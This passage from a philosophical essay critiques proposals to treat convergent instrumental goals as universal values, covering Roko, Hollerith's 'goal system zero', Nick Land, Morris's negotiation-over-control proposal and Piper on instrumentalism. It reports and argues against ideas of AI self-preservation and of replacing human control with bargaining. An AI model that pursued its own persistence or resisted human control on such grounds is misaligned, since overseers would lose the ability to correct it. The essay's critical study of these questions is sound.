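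A reader who was partly sympathetic to Roko suggested that power is good when held by people who do more good than harm, because it increases both the good and the harm they do. If power doubles everything people do, someone who does 3 units of good and 1 of harm goes from a net gain of 2 to a net gain of 4, while someone who does 1 unit of good and 3 of harm goes from a net loss of 2 to a net loss of 4. This seems sensible, but it treats power as a means and requires a separate standard for telling good from harm.

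### What Roko conceded

After long thought, Roko replied to Yudkowsky that the criticism was largely correct. He accepted that being impressed by universality is itself a preference, which anyone can reject, and he now called the concept of objective morality "nonsense". He thought he could probably still save the idea of an objectively canonical system of values, but he no longer thought it mattered.

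Roko also still thought it had been useful to try to formalize the philosophy of transhumanism, the movement that hopes to improve human beings through technology. He thought his proposal made concrete a common theme in that movement, which he called "techno-worship", and that Yudkowsky's criticism therefore applied to the theme as well. He had never wanted anyone to build the proposal into a machine. He preferred to give a machine the values people already have, because he thought relying on a new philosophical idea would be far too dangerous.

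Even the part he thought he could save is doubtful, because a canonical set of values can't depend on an arbitrary choice of how to weight minds.

### Goal system zero

Richard Hollerith had held similar ideas for longer than Roko. His goal system zero has only two aims, to secure the process that carries out its goals and to improve that process's model of reality. He thought the first would probably involve sending machines away from Earth in all directions at a large fraction of the speed of light, and developing the ability to perform vast computations. The second would rely mainly on physics and cosmology.

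Because Hollerith states these aims directly, he doesn't need to count how many minds share them, and he avoids the problem of groups and weights. But the purpose of the process is unclear. If it has no goals beyond these two, it protects itself so that it can go on protecting itself, and studies physics to protect itself better.

One of Hollerith's supporters argued that human goals are no better. If people wanted happiness, they should all be willing to let a machine stimulate their brains into permanent bliss, but most aren't. The supporter concluded that we need something like a zero goal instead. A simpler conclusion is that people want other things besides happiness, such as real friends and real achievements.

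### Land's view that there are no other ends

Roko thought universal means should become our ends. In 2013 the philosopher Nick Land went further and argued that Omohundro's drives are the only real ends. In his view, every final goal found in nature began as a useful means that grew out of all proportion.

This has some truth as history. Many things we want for their own sake, such as food, sex and status, helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. John Stuart Mill described a similar change within a single life, in which people who first want money for what it buys may come to want it for itself.

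But a goal can become independent of the means it grew out of. A musician may owe her love of music to something that once helped people survive, and still sacrifice money, sleep and even her health for it. Calling her love of music an overgrown means, as Land can, explains how she came to have a new purpose, but it doesn't show that her real purpose is survival. We also have no reason to pursue something just because our goals grew out of it. Natural selection favored animals that spread their genes, but Yudkowsky asks why any human being should therefore make that their aim.

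### Convergent goals as a basis for peace

Morris (2025), in *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)*, calls convergent instrumental goals "the architecture of universal values". The proposal starts from a theory about the origin of life, in which networks of molecules sustain themselves because each helps to produce others. Morris argues that minds have a similar structure made up of three parts:

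- autonomy, the ability to form and pursue one's own goals
- persistence, or continuing to exist
- acquiring knowledge

On this account, each of the three parts depends on the other two, and a mind that lost any of them would collapse. The three parts do not include power, which Morris considers neither inherent in intelligence nor useful for every goal. Morris thinks agents seek power only under particular pressures.

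Morris blames many of these pressures on our biology. Humans are heterotrophs, organisms that live by consuming others, and we pass our competitive habits on to machines through the data and incentives we use to train them. Trees and algae make their own food and are generally less hostile. An advanced AI could live more like them, so Morris recommends negotiating with it based on shared goals instead of trying to control it.

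Unlike Roko, Morris treats the three goals only as means and calls their predictive power "value-neutral". For Morris, they matter because they might give humans and machines something to bargain about, not as a guide to what is worth wanting.

This version avoids the driving objection, but not Carl's. A machine that wants to preserve its own autonomy need not want to preserve ours. Even trees compete for light, as Morris acknowledges, and a taller tree may shade its neighbor to death. Morris relies on the parties' goals being interdependent, so that each does better if the other survives. That may be true for a while, since AI systems currently depend on people for electricity and repairs, but it would be true because of that dependence, not because both sides have the same kind of goal.

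Morris also claims that an instrumentally rational superintelligence can't be indifferent to a valid reason to negotiate. That is true, but whether it has such a reason depends on what it wants and what else it could do. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, an agent trades only as long as trading gains it more than force would.

The evidence that minds in general have these goals is also weaker than it looks. Morris compares trees, slime molds, octopuses, economies and AI systems, and credits nearly all of them with self-preservation and learning. But we mostly observe systems that have lasted, and few systems with no tendency to preserve themselves would still be around to study. Something can also act for a goal without needing to persist for long, like the man who wants only to vote once.

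### A justification that still depends on ends

Two decades earlier, the philosopher Adrian Piper had identified a more general problem with arguments like Roko's. *Instrumentalism, Objectivity, and Moral Justification* (Piper 1986) examines the idea that we can justify a moral theory by proving that what it prescribes is the best means to anyone's final ends, whatever they are. Piper calls this instrumentalism and finds versions of it in Thomas Hobbes, Henry Sidgwick and Rawls, among others.

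She explains its appeal by comparing it with science. We trust an experiment more when observers with no stake in the result can repeat it. Similarly, if a rule of conduct also serves people who don't care about my goals, the case for it doesn't seem to depend on what I happen to want.

Courtesy is her example of a rule that might pass this test. Being polite means giving up a few chances to be rude, but you can take out your irritation on a pillow instead. Polite people get more help, and you can't know in advance whose help you will need. Courtesy therefore serves a very wide range of ends, as long as other people don't seem to see your ends as a threat to theirs. But it also serves immoral ends, as when a politician uses courtesy to collect favors that help him ruin his enemies. The more kinds of ends a rule serves, the less we can infer from its usefulness about whether it is morally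 right.

We could try to fix this by considering only good ends. Giving your money away is an excellent means of ending a famine, but it does little for somebody who wants expensive clothes. Piper calls an act that serves only a limited range of ends a "shrinking means". The argument for such an act no longer gives people who lack those ends a reason to do it, and they are often the people it is most important for a moral theory to address.

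She adds that efficiency is irrelevant to such an argument. A generous person, she says, would find handing out leaflets against the famine just as justified as giving money, even if the leaflets did less good. This seems wrong, because someone who cares about hungry people, and not only about acting generously, will want to know that $100 buys 50 meals as a donation and leads to only five when spent on leaflets. But Piper's main point doesn't depend on this claim. Efficiency still cannot justify the generous person's ends, which have to come from somewhere else.

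Even a means that served everybody's ends would have this problem. I might have a reason to adopt it that didn't depend on my own ends, but it would depend on everyone else's, and the justification could disappear if those ends changed. Piper concludes that this kind of argument can approach an objective moral justification but never reach one. Her later book, *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, adds that moral theories are supposed to guide us when self-interest hides the right thing to do. A theory that told us to be honest only when honesty was useful would fail to do this.

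Gewirth and Korsgaard hope to avoid the difficulty by starting from what acting requires, whatever the agent's ends. Roko has no such starting point. He recommends certain means because they serve all our other ends, then proposes replacing those ends with the means. If an agent did this completely, its means would serve only one another. For example, it would gather energy to learn more, and use what it learned to gather more energy.
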